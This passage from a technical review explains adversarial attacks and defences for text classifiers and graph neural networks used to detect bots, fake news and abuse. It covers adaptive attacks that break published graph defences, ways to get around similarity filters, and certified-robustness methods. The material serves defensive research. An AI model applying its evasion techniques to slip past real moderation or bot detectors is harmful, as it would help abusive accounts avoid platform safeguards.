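| All nodes jointly | 83.6% | 74.0% | 79.9% | 67.1% |

Computing the perturbations jointly worked best on every network, but beat the plain method by at most about one point. The training also rewarded confident predictions, which may explain part of the gain over ordinary training. *Virtual Adversarial Training on Graph Convolutional Networks in Node Classification* (2019) describes a similar method, including a version that uses fewer computing resources for nodes whose features are mostly zeros.

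GraphAT, from Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, uses the links more directly. For each node i, it looks for the small change r in the node's features that makes its prediction differ most from those of its neighbours:

max over |r| ≤ ε of the sum over neighbours j of D( f(xᵢ + r), f(xⱼ) )

Training then reduces this difference. Feng and colleagues reported that a GCN trained this way was 4.51% more accurate than one trained ordinarily, with larger gains for nodes with few links.

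GraphAT assumes that linked nodes usually belong to the same class. This is reasonable for scientific papers that cite each other, but the attacks on bot and fake-news detectors exploited the same assumption by connecting suspicious accounts or stories to respectable ones. Training a detector to give neighbouring accounts more similar predictions could make those attacks easier.

FLAG extended feature perturbations to large graphs. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, designed it to work with any GNN and for node classification, link prediction and graph classification. Chen Zhu, who had led the work on FreeLB, also worked on FLAG. As with FreeLB, the main aim was better performance on ordinary test data.

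Perturbing features may be more realistic for social-media accounts than for text. In the TwiBot-22 dataset, the number of accounts that a user follows has a standard deviation of 15,782, so a perturbation of 0.01 standard deviations means following 158 more accounts, which a bot can do. But if a feature is an embedding of the account's posts, the perturbed version again may not match any real text. Feature perturbations also leave the links unchanged. Training against changed links is a separate problem, and Gosch and colleagues found that earlier gains on it came mostly from another part of the training procedure.

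### Why accuracy rises for text and falls for images

Adversarial training usually reduces the clean accuracy of image models. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, and call it surprising that adversarial training increases clean accuracy in language models.

This is probably partly because researchers choose the size of the perturbation, ε, for different reasons. On CIFAR-10 they set it at 8/255 because they want to withstand attacks of that strength, and they accept some loss of accuracy. Miyato and colleagues instead chose the ε that worked best on held-out reviews, and SMART's ε was only 0.00001. Adversarial training is unlikely to reduce accuracy much when researchers can choose whichever ε helps most, including a very small one.

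The amount of labelled data also matters. A large language model can easily overfit a few thousand examples, and both FreeLB and SMART brought much larger gains on the small RTE dataset than on the larger MNLI. Neither explanation requires text to be inherently easier to protect than images.

### Testing it against word replacement

Perturbing embeddings can reach points that no word occupies, so Zhu and colleagues argue that it is strictly stronger than attacking with real text. This holds only if the budget is large enough to reach the replacement words too. In the earlier example, the vector for "fool" is 0.89 away from the one for "idiot", so training with ε = 0.3 does not reach "fool", though it covers many points near "idiot" that no attacker could use.

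Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested whether such training helps against real attacks. They trained BERT with ten existing defences and attacked each version with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. The attacks queried the defended model itself to search for its remaining weaknesses.

Every attack had the same limits: at most 50 candidate replacements for each word, a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, and at most 50 queries for each word in the text. Attackers could change up to 30% of the words in AG News, a collection of short news items averaging 44 words, and up to 10% in IMDB reviews, which averaged 208 words.

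Li and colleagues also tested FreeLB++, their own variant of FreeLB. It removes the fixed limit on the perturbation's length, so the perturbation can move about t · α after t steps of length α. They used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The table shows accuracy before and during attacks. "Attacked texts added" means that the training data included examples with words actually replaced.

| Training method | AG News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
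|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

A method designed for regularisation therefore also provided some protection. FreeLB++ increased accuracy under TextFooler by more than 30 points on both datasets and raised clean accuracy by about a point or less. Its accuracy under TextBugger on AG News was even higher, at 55.9%, compared with 23.5% after ordinary training.

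Plain FreeLB did slightly better than FreeLB++ against BERT-Attack on AG News. In a separate experiment with FreeLB, raising the perturbation limit from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%, but accuracy under BERT-Attack fell slightly, from 43.6% to 42.5%. One possible reason is that TextFooler chooses words with similar embeddings, which a larger perturbation is more likely to reach, while BERT-Attack chooses words that fit the context. But FreeLB++ did much better than FreeLB against BERT-Attack on IMDB, so this can't be the whole explanation.

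Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps, while the accuracy of FreeLB++ under attack peaked at 30. Li and colleagues suggest that with too many steps, the perturbations become so large that the model learns from inputs unlike any real text. The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness seen with images therefore also appears with text when researchers choose the perturbation for robustness. In these tests it was mild enough that clean accuracy stayed above its original level.

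Attacks also took more queries against FreeLB++. TextFooler averaged 1,026 per IMDB review, compared with 488 against ordinary BERT. At 50 submissions a day, the average attack would take about three weeks instead of ten days.

These results do not mean that half of all attacks on a platform would fail. Li and colleagues used three existing attacks and did not design one to exploit FreeLB++. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning on Social Network* (2021) warns that new methods can always break an improved model. The similarity limit of 0.84 was also well below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues needed for altered texts to keep their meaning, although the two studies used different sentence encoders.

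If an attack changes a text's meaning, a model that keeps its original prediction may be wrong. This matters little when classifying news by topic, because replacing one word usually leaves the topic unchanged. But a fact checker should respond when a date changes, and the embeddings of two neighbouring years may be close together. Training it to ignore small changes in embeddings could make it miss details it needs to check.

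### Training on replaced words and rewritten posts

An advantage of training on attacked texts is that every example is something a user could post. But the defender has to know which attack to prepare for, and each post has too many variants to cover. If each word in a 20-word post has three possible synonyms, the post has 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) versions. This may be why the method helped so little on long IMDB reviews, where accuracy under BERT-Attack rose only from 5.8% to 7.4%.

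Some methods combine real words with continuous perturbations. DNE and ASCC, two of the defences that Li and colleagues tested, train on mixtures of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. If the synonyms of "idiot" are "fool" and "moron", the mixtures cover all three words and every point between them, but leave out directions that lead to no useful word.

The weakness of this approach is the list of synonyms. When DNE used the attacker's own list on AG News, its accuracy under TextFooler was 44.9%. With a different list it was 28.7%, although the two lists overlapped considerably. The same change lowered ASCC's accuracy from 39.0% to 28.2%. The lower figures are more realistic because a platform cannot control which synonyms people use. FreeLB++, which doesn't use a list, did better than either method.

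However, perturbing embeddings cannot represent every change an attacker might make, because it leaves the number and order of the words the same. TREPAT's rephrasings, for example, can turn three words into two, and a misspelling can split one word into several fragments. To prepare a classifier for these changes, a platform would have to train it on misspelled and rephrased posts.

For fake news detection, a language model could rewrite each training article in a neutral style and a sensational one. If both versions kept the original label, the detector could no longer rely on tone and would have to use the content. This would be the wrong approach for detecting hyperpartisan news or propaganda, where the label often depends on style. Rewriting can also remove the abuse from an abusive message, so copying the old label would introduce errors into the training data.

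Neither perturbing embeddings nor training on attacked texts has proved reliable on social-media tasks. In the toxicity experiments, perturbing embeddings protected RoBERTa better than training on attacked texts did when tested on Jigsaw, but less well on ToxiGen. At InCrediblAE, training on attacked texts did not stop the teams from finding adversarial examples for nearly all the texts.

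## Graph defences tested by attacks designed against them

Researchers once relied on existing attacks to test defences for image classifiers, as Li and colleagues did with FreeLB++. Many of those image defences turned out to be much weaker than they had seemed. Researchers later made the same mistake when they tested graph defences.

### What happened to image defences

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that attackers could easily get around ten methods for detecting adversarial images. A year later, Anish Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defences they studied. Mujkanovic and colleagues recount this history in their study of graph defences and explain that those seven relied on obscured gradients, sometimes without their developers realising it.

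A defence obscures gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying a picture. Raising a value from 0.43 to 0.44 makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising it to 0.46, which is within the usual budget of 8/255, changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5 and may help change the label. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing gradients, then put it back to check whether the altered picture fools the real system.

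This is an adaptive attack. Since those two studies, image researchers have treated such attacks as the standard test of a defence.

### Cleaning up the links

Many graph defences try to remove or weaken an attacker's links. Jaccard-GCN does this before it trains an ordinary GCN, by deleting links between nodes whose features are too different. If the features record which words a paper or profile contains, the Jaccard similarity of two nodes is

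words that both contain / words that at least one contains

Suppose one profile contains "football", "Leeds" and "dad", and another contains "football", "Leeds", "crypto" and "trading". They share two of five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.4. Mujkanovic and colleagues set the threshold at zero, so the filter removed only links between papers with no words in common.

SVD-GCN processes all the links together, as a table with a 1 for each link and a 0 everywhere else. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much they contribute. A large, close-knit community produces a strong pattern, while a stray link between two communities mostly affects weak ones. SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest patterns, for example the top 50, and classifies nodes using the simplified table, called a low-rank approximation. Its developers had noticed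 that Nettack mainly affected the weak patterns.

ProGNN learns a cleaner table of links, S, while it trains the classifier. Training minimises

loss = classification + change + dissimilarity + rank + density

The change term grows as S differs more from the original network, and the dissimilarity term grows if S links nodes with different features. The last two terms are smaller for tables with few patterns and few links.

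Before each layer of the neural network, GNNGuard compares the vectors of linked nodes, ignores links with a cosine similarity below 0.1, and weights the others by their similarity. If an account's three neighbours have similarities to it of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05, GNNGuard ignores the third and gives the other two starting weights of 0.67 and 0.33.

Image classifiers have no direct equivalent of a similarity filter. On a graph, a defender can compare the features of two linked nodes to check whether they seem to belong together, but a pixel has only its brightness. A defender could smooth out differences between neighbouring pixels, though an attacker cannot choose which pixels are neighbours in the way that an attacker on a network chooses which nodes to connect.

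These filters assume homophily, the tendency of similar nodes to link to each other. In the citation networks that Mujkanovic and colleagues used, 80% of Cora-ML's links and 74% of CiteSeer's join papers of the same class. But in a social network, a journalist may follow politicians from every party, and a company may reply to customers who have nothing in common with it. A strict filter would delete many such links. The filters also need features to compare, and some networks, such as PolBlogs, have none.

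Even where homophily holds, an attacker can link to nodes that look similar but belong to another class. This makes it easy to evade filters based on the patterns of a single attack, such as Nettack.

### Choosing seven defences to attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues categorised 49 published defences and found that hardly any of their developers had tried an adaptive attack. Most had designed changes to attack an ordinary GCN and then applied them to the defended model. This tests whether the changes transfer, but the attacker never searches for weaknesses in the defence itself.

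The researchers chose seven defences, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiments. Besides the four described above, they tested:

- RGCN, which represents each node by a probability distribution and gives less weight to uncertain features.
- GRAND, which randomly blanks out nodes' features during training and rewards the model for making consistent predictions.
- Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over a node's neighbours with something closer to a median. If five neighbours score 0.9 and an attacker adds four that score 0, the average falls to 0.5, but the median stays at 0.9.

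They used versions of Cora-ML and CiteSeer with 2,485 and 2,110 papers, smaller than those in the earlier studies. They also tuned the settings of most defences to make them more robust, and did the same for the undefended GCN to keep the comparison fair.

Some attacks needed little adaptation. Against Jaccard-GCN, the researchers only had to stop Nettack from choosing links that the filter would delete, and a first working version took about half an hour. For attacks on single nodes, they often used brute force. They tried every possible change to the links of the target and its neighbours, made the one that harmed the defended model most, and repeated the process. This method adapts to any defence automatically because it tests each change on the defended model itself.

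The usual training loss keeps rising as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so an attack that maximises it can waste link changes on nodes the model already misclassifies. The attacks on the whole network therefore maximised losses that level off after a node has changed class.

### Breaking the low-rank defence

SVD-GCN was harder to attack. Nettack wasted its budget on links that the low-rank approximation then removed, and the gradients of the decomposition were too unstable to be useful. The researchers solved this by replacing the decomposition with a simpler calculation while they searched for links:

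1. Write the changed network as A + C, where A is the table of original links and C contains the attacker's changes.
2. Find the strongest patterns in A.
3. For each node, calculate how much of a change to its links those patterns would preserve, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
4. Give each pair of nodes a weight w, equal to the average of the two nodes' values.
5. Treat the approximation of A as fixed and add each change in C multiplied by its weight. The gradient of this calculation is stable.
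6. Use the gradient to choose links, then test them on the complete defence, including the real decomposition.

Suppose a network consists of two popular accounts, each linked to 50 others that have no other links. Four patterns describe this network exactly. The value in step 3 is 1 for each popular account and 1/50 (0.02) for each of the others. A new link between the two popular accounts has a weight of 1, so the attacker can expect it to survive. A new link between one popular account and an account linked to the other has a weight of 0.51, and one between two of the less popular accounts has a weight of 0.02. The attacker should ignore this last kind of link because the defence would remove it.

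The real attack also favoured nodes with many links. In the two tests on the whole network, it reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 24% by poisoning, with a budget of 2.5% of the links, and to 9% by evasion, with a budget of 5%. An undefended GCN did much better.

A first version of this attack took three days. SVD-GCN's developers had tried their own adaptive attack, but it did less damage than this one, even though it could add fractions of links throughout the network and a real attacker can add only whole ones.

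The reasoning behind the defence was also flawed. Mujkanovic and colleagues found effective attacks on an ordinary GCN that changed the strong patterns, so removing the weak ones would not have stopped these attacks.

### Attacking the other defences

Changes designed against ProGNN at first worked only if the defender trained the model from the same random starting point as the attacker had used. To avoid this, the researchers trained several copies from different starting points and used a randomly chosen copy for each PGD step. They also left out the rank term when computing gradients and started the attack from changes that had worked against an undefended GCN.

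GNNGuard's standard code does not compute gradients through its similarity weights. The researchers had to restore these gradients and then prevent numerical errors from dividing by very small numbers. The resulting attack linked nodes with very similar features, presumably to get past the filter. It also deleted more links than attacks on most other defences, which makes sense because filtering out suspicious new links doesn't restore deleted ones.

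Of the seven defences, only SVD-GCN addressed changes to nodes' features. In preliminary tests, it was not much better than an undefended GCN at resisting such changes, even when the attack was not adaptive.

### Compared with no defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on a single budget. For attacks on the whole network, they plotted accuracy against the number of changed links and measured the area under the curve but above the accuracy of a classifier that ignores links, because a defender whose GNN does worse than that classifier would be better off ignoring the links too. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve.

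On average, these measures were about 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN. In the tests on the whole network, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage in some settings, but less than their developers had reported. GRAND did well on CiteSeer but less well on Cora-ML.

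Defences that were more accurate on unchanged networks also tended to be more robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues did not rule out that stronger graph defences would face the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness as image models.

Most of these defences are too slow for large networks, but the researchers tried a simple similarity filter on arXiv, a citation network of about 169,000 papers. The filter helped against a transferred attack. Under an adaptive attack it did slightly worse than no defence, although this result comes from a single run.

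These white-box attacks assume more knowledge than someone outside a platform would have. Many of the defences stopped the standard version of Nettack, so they might still be useful against an attacker who relies on existing tools. But keeping the defence secret would not always be enough, because changes designed against one defence often worked against others, and those designed against ProGNN transferred especially well. Mujkanovic and colleagues released their altered networks as a minimum test for new defences. A weak defence can still pass this test, as SVD-GCN would partly have done if the collection had not included the attacks designed against it.

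### Perfect robustness by memorising

The study left out adversarial training, partly because it seemed unsolved for changed links. Gosch and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the study, looked into why. The objective is the same as for images, except that the inner search changes links instead of pixels. However, researchers had tested the resulting models differently from image models.

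In transductive learning, the standard setting, the model is trained on the features and links of the nodes it will later label. In an evasion test, the attacker changes the links only after training.

A model could pass this test by storing a copy of the original network and classifying that copy whenever it received an altered version. Its accuracy under attack would equal its clean accuracy, however many links the attacker changed.

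Gosch and colleagues proved that this is also an optimal solution to the adversarial training problem. An attacker can always choose to change nothing, so for any model

errors under attack ≥ errors without an attack

If a model makes as few errors as possible without an attack, adding a stored copy of the graph keeps it from making more under attack, and no other model can do better. But the resulting model would be useless on a platform because it would ignore every new account and every genuine new link.

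Image classifiers do not have this problem, because their test pictures are not in the training set.

Earlier methods gave the model information about the network through self-training, without storing the network itself. Self-training means training one model on the labelled nodes, using it to predict labels for all the others, and then training a second model on both the real and the predicted labels. Since the first model makes its predictions from the unaltered network, the second can learn the labels predicted for the test nodes before any attack.

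Xu and colleagues combined self-training with adversarial training on changed links. When Gosch and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Cora, most of the robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and using it alone could make the model less robust.

They also showed that a trained model could come close to the theoretical result. They trained GPRGNN, a more flexible network, against an attacker who could change as many links as Cora contained. Its accuracy was 82.0% on the original network and 81.7% after PGD changed that many links. None of the four attacks tried on Cora reduced it below 80.6%. The model had largely learned to match each node's features to its predicted label and ignore the links.

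### Testing on nodes the model has not seen

Gosch and colleagues therefore removed the test nodes, 10% of the total, from most of the networks before training. For some networks they used an existing split. They added the test nodes back only for the test, so the model could not have memorised their labels. They still allowed self-training, because it no longer revealed anything about the test nodes.

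Their second change was to use networks that can learn how far to look for information. GPRGNN first processes each node's own features into a table H, then combines information from up to ten links away:

prediction = softmax(γ₀H + γ₁LH + γ₂L²H + … + γ₁₀L¹⁰H)

Multiplying by L spreads information across one link, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. A GCN combines information from neighbours in a fixed way, but GPRGNN learns the weights γ during training.

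Suppose a bot's own score is 0.9, its direct neighbours average 0.1 because it has followed many respectable accounts, and accounts two links away average 0.6. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the combined score is 0.36, and the bot passes as human. If training against such attacks changes the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the score rises to 0.68 and the detector catches the bot. But a bot could then gain more by changing its own profile.

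The researchers also designed LR-BCD, the attack that limits changes to each node as well as to the whole network. In earlier work with artificial networks, Gosch and others had found that changing more links than a node has usually changes its correct label too. In most tests they therefore allowed each node to gain or lose at most half its number of links, rounded down. The attack works as follows:

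1. Choose a random block of possible links, usually 500,000.
2. Take a gradient step, treating each change as a number between 0 and 1.
3. Sort the changes from highest to lowest and accept them in that order, skipping any that would exceed a node's limit. Stop when the overall budget runs out.
4. Keep the most promising changes, replace the others with new random pairs, and repeat from step 2.
5. At the end, apply the same limits while choosing whole links.

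For example, suppose the overall budget is two changes. Accounts A, B, C and D have 4, 2, 2 and 6 links, so their limits are 2, 1, 1 and 3 changes. The highest-scoring changes are, in order, A–B, B–D and C–D. LR-BCD accepts A–B, skips B–D because B has reached its limit, and accepts C–D. An attack with only an overall budget would choose A–B and B–D, which could remove both of B's links or double their number.

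Working on one block at a time saves memory. Adversarial training on the arXiv graph needed less than 20 gigabytes, whereas Xu and colleagues' method, which considers every pair of nodes, would have needed several terabytes.

### How much adversarial training helped

The table shows accuracy after the LR-BCD attack, with an overall budget of 25% of the test nodes' links. It targeted each trained model directly. Soft-Median-GDC was one of the stronger defences in the earlier study.

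| Model and training | Cora | Cora-ML | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 47.9% | 48.5% | 45.3% |
| GCN, self-training | 57.3% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| GCN, self-training and adversarial | 58.3% | 59.4% | 56.2% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 62.7% | 65.5% | 61.5% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 61.7% | 57.0% | 50.8% |
| GPRGNN, self-training | 67.6% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial | 70.0% | 74.4% | 70.1% |

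GPRGNN with both kinds of training was the most robust model on all three networks. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher than an ordinary GCN's, at 73.7% compared with 72.0% on CiteSeer.

Self-training still accounted for much of the improvement. On CiteSeer it raised GPRGNN's accuracy under attack by 12.9 points, and adversarial training added another 6.4. On Cora-ML the two contributed about equally. Adversarial training did little for the GCN, which suggests that a model must be able to adjust how it uses links before it can learn to resist changes to them.

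The earlier averaging example does not explain why attacks within these limits did so much damage. If all of an account's neighbours score 0.9 and it gains half as many new ones that score 0.1, its average falls only to 0.63 and its label stays the same. Real nodes often have neighbours of several classes, so fewer changes may be enough to flip their labels. The attacker can also change the links of a node's neighbours.

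When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN without the limits on individual nodes, its learned weights resembled those of a model for which the links carry no useful information. With the limits, it continued to use the links.

On Cora and Cora-ML, the model trained without limits on individual nodes, which ignored most of the links, was more robust than the model trained with them, even against LR-BCD, though its clean accuracy was slightly lower. On CiteSeer, each model did best against the kind of attack used in its training. A platform might still prefer a detector that uses links, since accounts in a coordinated campaign may look innocent when examined individually.

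The method also helped on networks where linked nodes often differ. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, GPRGNN trained with the method reached 62.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 49.7% with ordinary training and 35.4% for a GCN. On Squirrel, where homophily does not hold, the corresponding figures were 33.8%, 28.4% and 15.8%. However, without an attack, the robust model's accuracy on Squirrel was 37.8%, below the GCN's 42.0%.

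Results on the arXiv dataset were less convincing. Gosch and colleagues report that in one comparison, it took twice as many changes to push the trained model's accuracy below that of a classifier that ignores links. But in their more detailed results for GPRGNN, training with LR-BCD changed accuracy under attack by −1.9 to +1.3 points.

These tests covered only evasion attacks on existing links. Mujkanovic and colleagues warned that adversarial training on a poisoned network could even reinforce the attack. Gosch and colleagues also did not test attacks that add new accounts, and they had no clear way to choose the right limit for each node.

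### Networks whose nodes contain text

*Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs*, a 2025 survey, suggests that language models could help defend against link attacks, because a classifier with better text features depends less on links. But social-media attackers can also rewrite posts, so depending more on text could make the classifier more vulnerable to those changes.

*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) presents BadGraph, an attack that changes both text and links. The table shows accuracy on Cora for two GNN designs, GIN and GraphSAGE. TF-IDF features count words and give more weight to rare ones. SBERT is a language model that turns text into an embedding.

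| Classifier and features | No attack | Text only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, TF-IDF | 85.9% | 84.4% | 77.0% | 63.0% |
| GIN, SBERT | 85.7% | 77.7% | 76.0% | 47.0% |
| GraphSAGE, TF-IDF | 85.0% | 73.9% | 76.4% | 54.7% |
| GraphSAGE, SBERT | 86.0% | 64.3% | 70.2% | 39.9% |

SBERT barely changed clean accuracy but made both classifiers more vulnerable to changed text. It did not protect them from this attack's link changes, although both scored about two points higher with SBERT under PGD. Changing text and links together caused a larger loss than the sum of the losses from changing each alone. Some of the extra loss may come from making more changes in total.

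Combined attacks were also usually stronger in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), especially when the attacker altered whole sentences. GraphSAGE was more resistant than other GNNs in that study, but it was the weaker of the two designs under BadGraph. GraphSAGE processes a node's own vector separately from its neighbours' vectors, which may help when an attacker changes links but not when the attacker rewrites the node's text.

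*TrustGLM* (2025) tests defences for models that combine a graph with a language model. Training on altered texts made one model, GraphPrompter, more robust to text attacks but did not restore its original accuracy. The effect of adversarial training on graph inputs varied between models and datasets, and no single defence worked against every kind of attack.

### Bots and fake news

The results from Mujkanovic and colleagues and from Gosch and colleagues come mainly from citation networks, where authors do not try to keep their papers from being classified and have little reason to cite unrelated work. Neither group tested a defence on bot or fake-news data.

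A similarity filter would probably not flag the real news that crowd workers share in the indirect fake-news attack described earlier, because they had shared real news before. In the single-account attack on bot detectors, an attacker who knew about the filter could make the two linked accounts similar enough to pass. Limits on individual nodes would not stop this attack either if the target already has several links, because the attack adds only one link.

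## Guarantees for words and links

Even a carefully designed adaptive attack may miss weaknesses that a better one would find. A robustness certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change within a stated budget can alter a particular prediction. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the classifier's prediction is both correct and certified. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack within the budget is at least as high as certified accuracy.

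### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain certificates for any image classifier. Instead of classifying a picture once, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each pixel's change comes from a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change shorter than R can alter the answer:

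R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The formula works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a shift. With the values above, a change of length 0.3 could at worst reduce the winner's share from 90% to 75%, and one of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%. The proof uses only the votes, so the network can be of any size or design. Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so the method estimates them cautiously from a large random sample.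 The certificate therefore holds with high probability.

The table shows results on ImageNet, with σ chosen separately for each radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These budgets are small compared with the changes allowed in the ImageNet tests described earlier, where shifting every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by the limit of 4/255 gives a change of length 6.1.

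### Random synonyms

Gaussian noise does not suit words or links, because the noise needs to turn one valid text or network into another. Adding 0.3 to "idiot" does not produce a word, and adding noise to a table of links would give every account a fractional or even negative link to every other account. A platform could add the noise to word embeddings, but the radius would then be a distance between vectors. In the earlier example, a radius of 0.64 around "idiot" includes "moron", which is 0.41 away, but not "fool", which is 0.89 away.

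*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with a random word from a set of similar ones, then classifies the copies and takes a majority vote. Suppose an attacker swaps "idiot" for "fool", and each word has 100 possible replacements, 90 of which they share. The swap can then change any label's share of the votes by at most 10 percentage points. Two such swaps can change it by up to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 points, so a two-class filter needs more than 69% of the votes to be certified against both.

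SAFER allows the attacker to replace every word in a review, so the sets must overlap almost completely, and they often do. If a word and all the words linked to it by chains of synonyms number fewer than the maximum set size, they all share the same set, and swapping one for another does not affect the vote. Larger sets overlap more but include less closely related words, as the results for a small convolutional network on IMDB film reviews show.

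| Maximum set size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With BERT, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35%, whereas an ordinary BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 20.1% in the same study. The guarantee covers only replacements from the defender's own synonym table, so it does not hold against misspellings or unlisted words. The convolutional network's certified accuracy on an Amazon dataset was only 24.9%.

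*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found a larger drop in clean accuracy. SAFER's had to fall from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness, because its sets connected many unrelated words. The study's best certified accuracy on IMDB was 76.45%, lower than the figure Ye and colleagues had reported, so results from different studies are not directly comparable.

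### Following every possible value through the network

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses interval bound propagation instead of sampling. This method calculates lower and upper limits for each number in the network across every combination of word replacements the attacker is allowed to make.

Suppose an attacker can replace "idiot", represented by the numbers (2.0, 1.0), with "fool", at (1.2, 1.4), or "moron", at (2.1, 0.6). The first number then lies between 1.2 and 2.1, and the second between 0.6 and 1.4. A filter that adds the two numbers and flags any total above 2 catches all three words, with totals of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.7. But the method covers every combination within the bounds, including (1.2, 0.6), which belongs to no word. Because that total is only 1.8, the method cannot certify the post.

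This looseness can grow from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to classify correctly even in the worst case the bounds allowed, and adjusted the word vectors during training to tighten the bounds. The table shows a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB. The attack was a version of the genetic algorithm described earlier.

| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
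|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Randomly altered texts added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Accuracy under the strongest possible attack lies between the two columns. For the network trained with interval bounds, the columns differ by less than one point, even though the typical review had about 10³¹ permitted versions. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%.

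*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same approach to character substitutions as well as synonyms. The approach has not worked for larger language models, because the bounds become too loose in a network as deep as BERT.

### Hiding most of the post

A defender who relies on a synonym table has to guess which replacements an attacker will use. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed the need to guess with a method called RanMASK. It hides random words in each copy of a text, classifies the copies and takes a vote. A copy that hides every word the attacker changed is identical to a copy of the original text with the same words hidden, whatever the new words are.

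Take a filter with two classes that keeps 4 words of a 20-word post and hides the other 16. If an attacker changes d words, the share of copies in which at least one of them is visible is

1 − C(20 − d, 4) / C(20, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 words from n. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 words from 20, and 3,876 of them leave out any given word, so a single changed word appears in 20% of the copies. In the worst case, all of these copies had voted for the correct label and now vote against it. To keep its majority, the correct label must therefore start with more than 50% plus the affected share.

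| Words changed | Copies affected | Votes needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | More than 70.0% |
| 2 | 36.8% | More than 86.8% |
| 3 | 50.9% | Impossible |

Keeping only two words would make it possible to certify up to five changes, but the filter would have to recognise abuse from two words at a time.

This is a serious problem if the abuse depends on a single word. If the filter keeps 4 of the 20 words, "idiot" appears in only 20% of the copies, so the majority vote may miss the insult even in the original post. To show "idiot" in most copies, the filter has to keep at least 11 words. But a misspelled "idiot" would then also appear in most copies, so the filter could not certify the post. Masking can certify a text only if the evidence for its label is spread over several words.

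Zeng and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On AG News, a topic classification task, they hid 90% of the words and still had 91.1% clean accuracy. They reported that more than half of the texts had certificates against changes to five words. On SST2, a set of short sentiment examples, hiding 90% of the words reduced accuracy to 49.6%, about the same as guessing. The best median certificate on SST2 covered changes to two words, and reaching it lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points.

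These radii are not strict guarantees. A strict guarantee would assume that every affected copy had voted for the correct label, whereas Zeng and colleagues estimated the share that had done so from the vote as a whole. In the 20-word example, this lowers the share of votes needed to certify a post against one changed word from 70% to 62.5%. The estimate is reasonable for randomly chosen words, but attackers choose words that matter. Suppose a filter flags every copy that shows "idiot" and 55% of the others, which gives 64% of the votes. This exceeds 62.5%, so the estimate certifies the post against any single changed word, yet misspelling "idiot" could reduce the vote to 44%.

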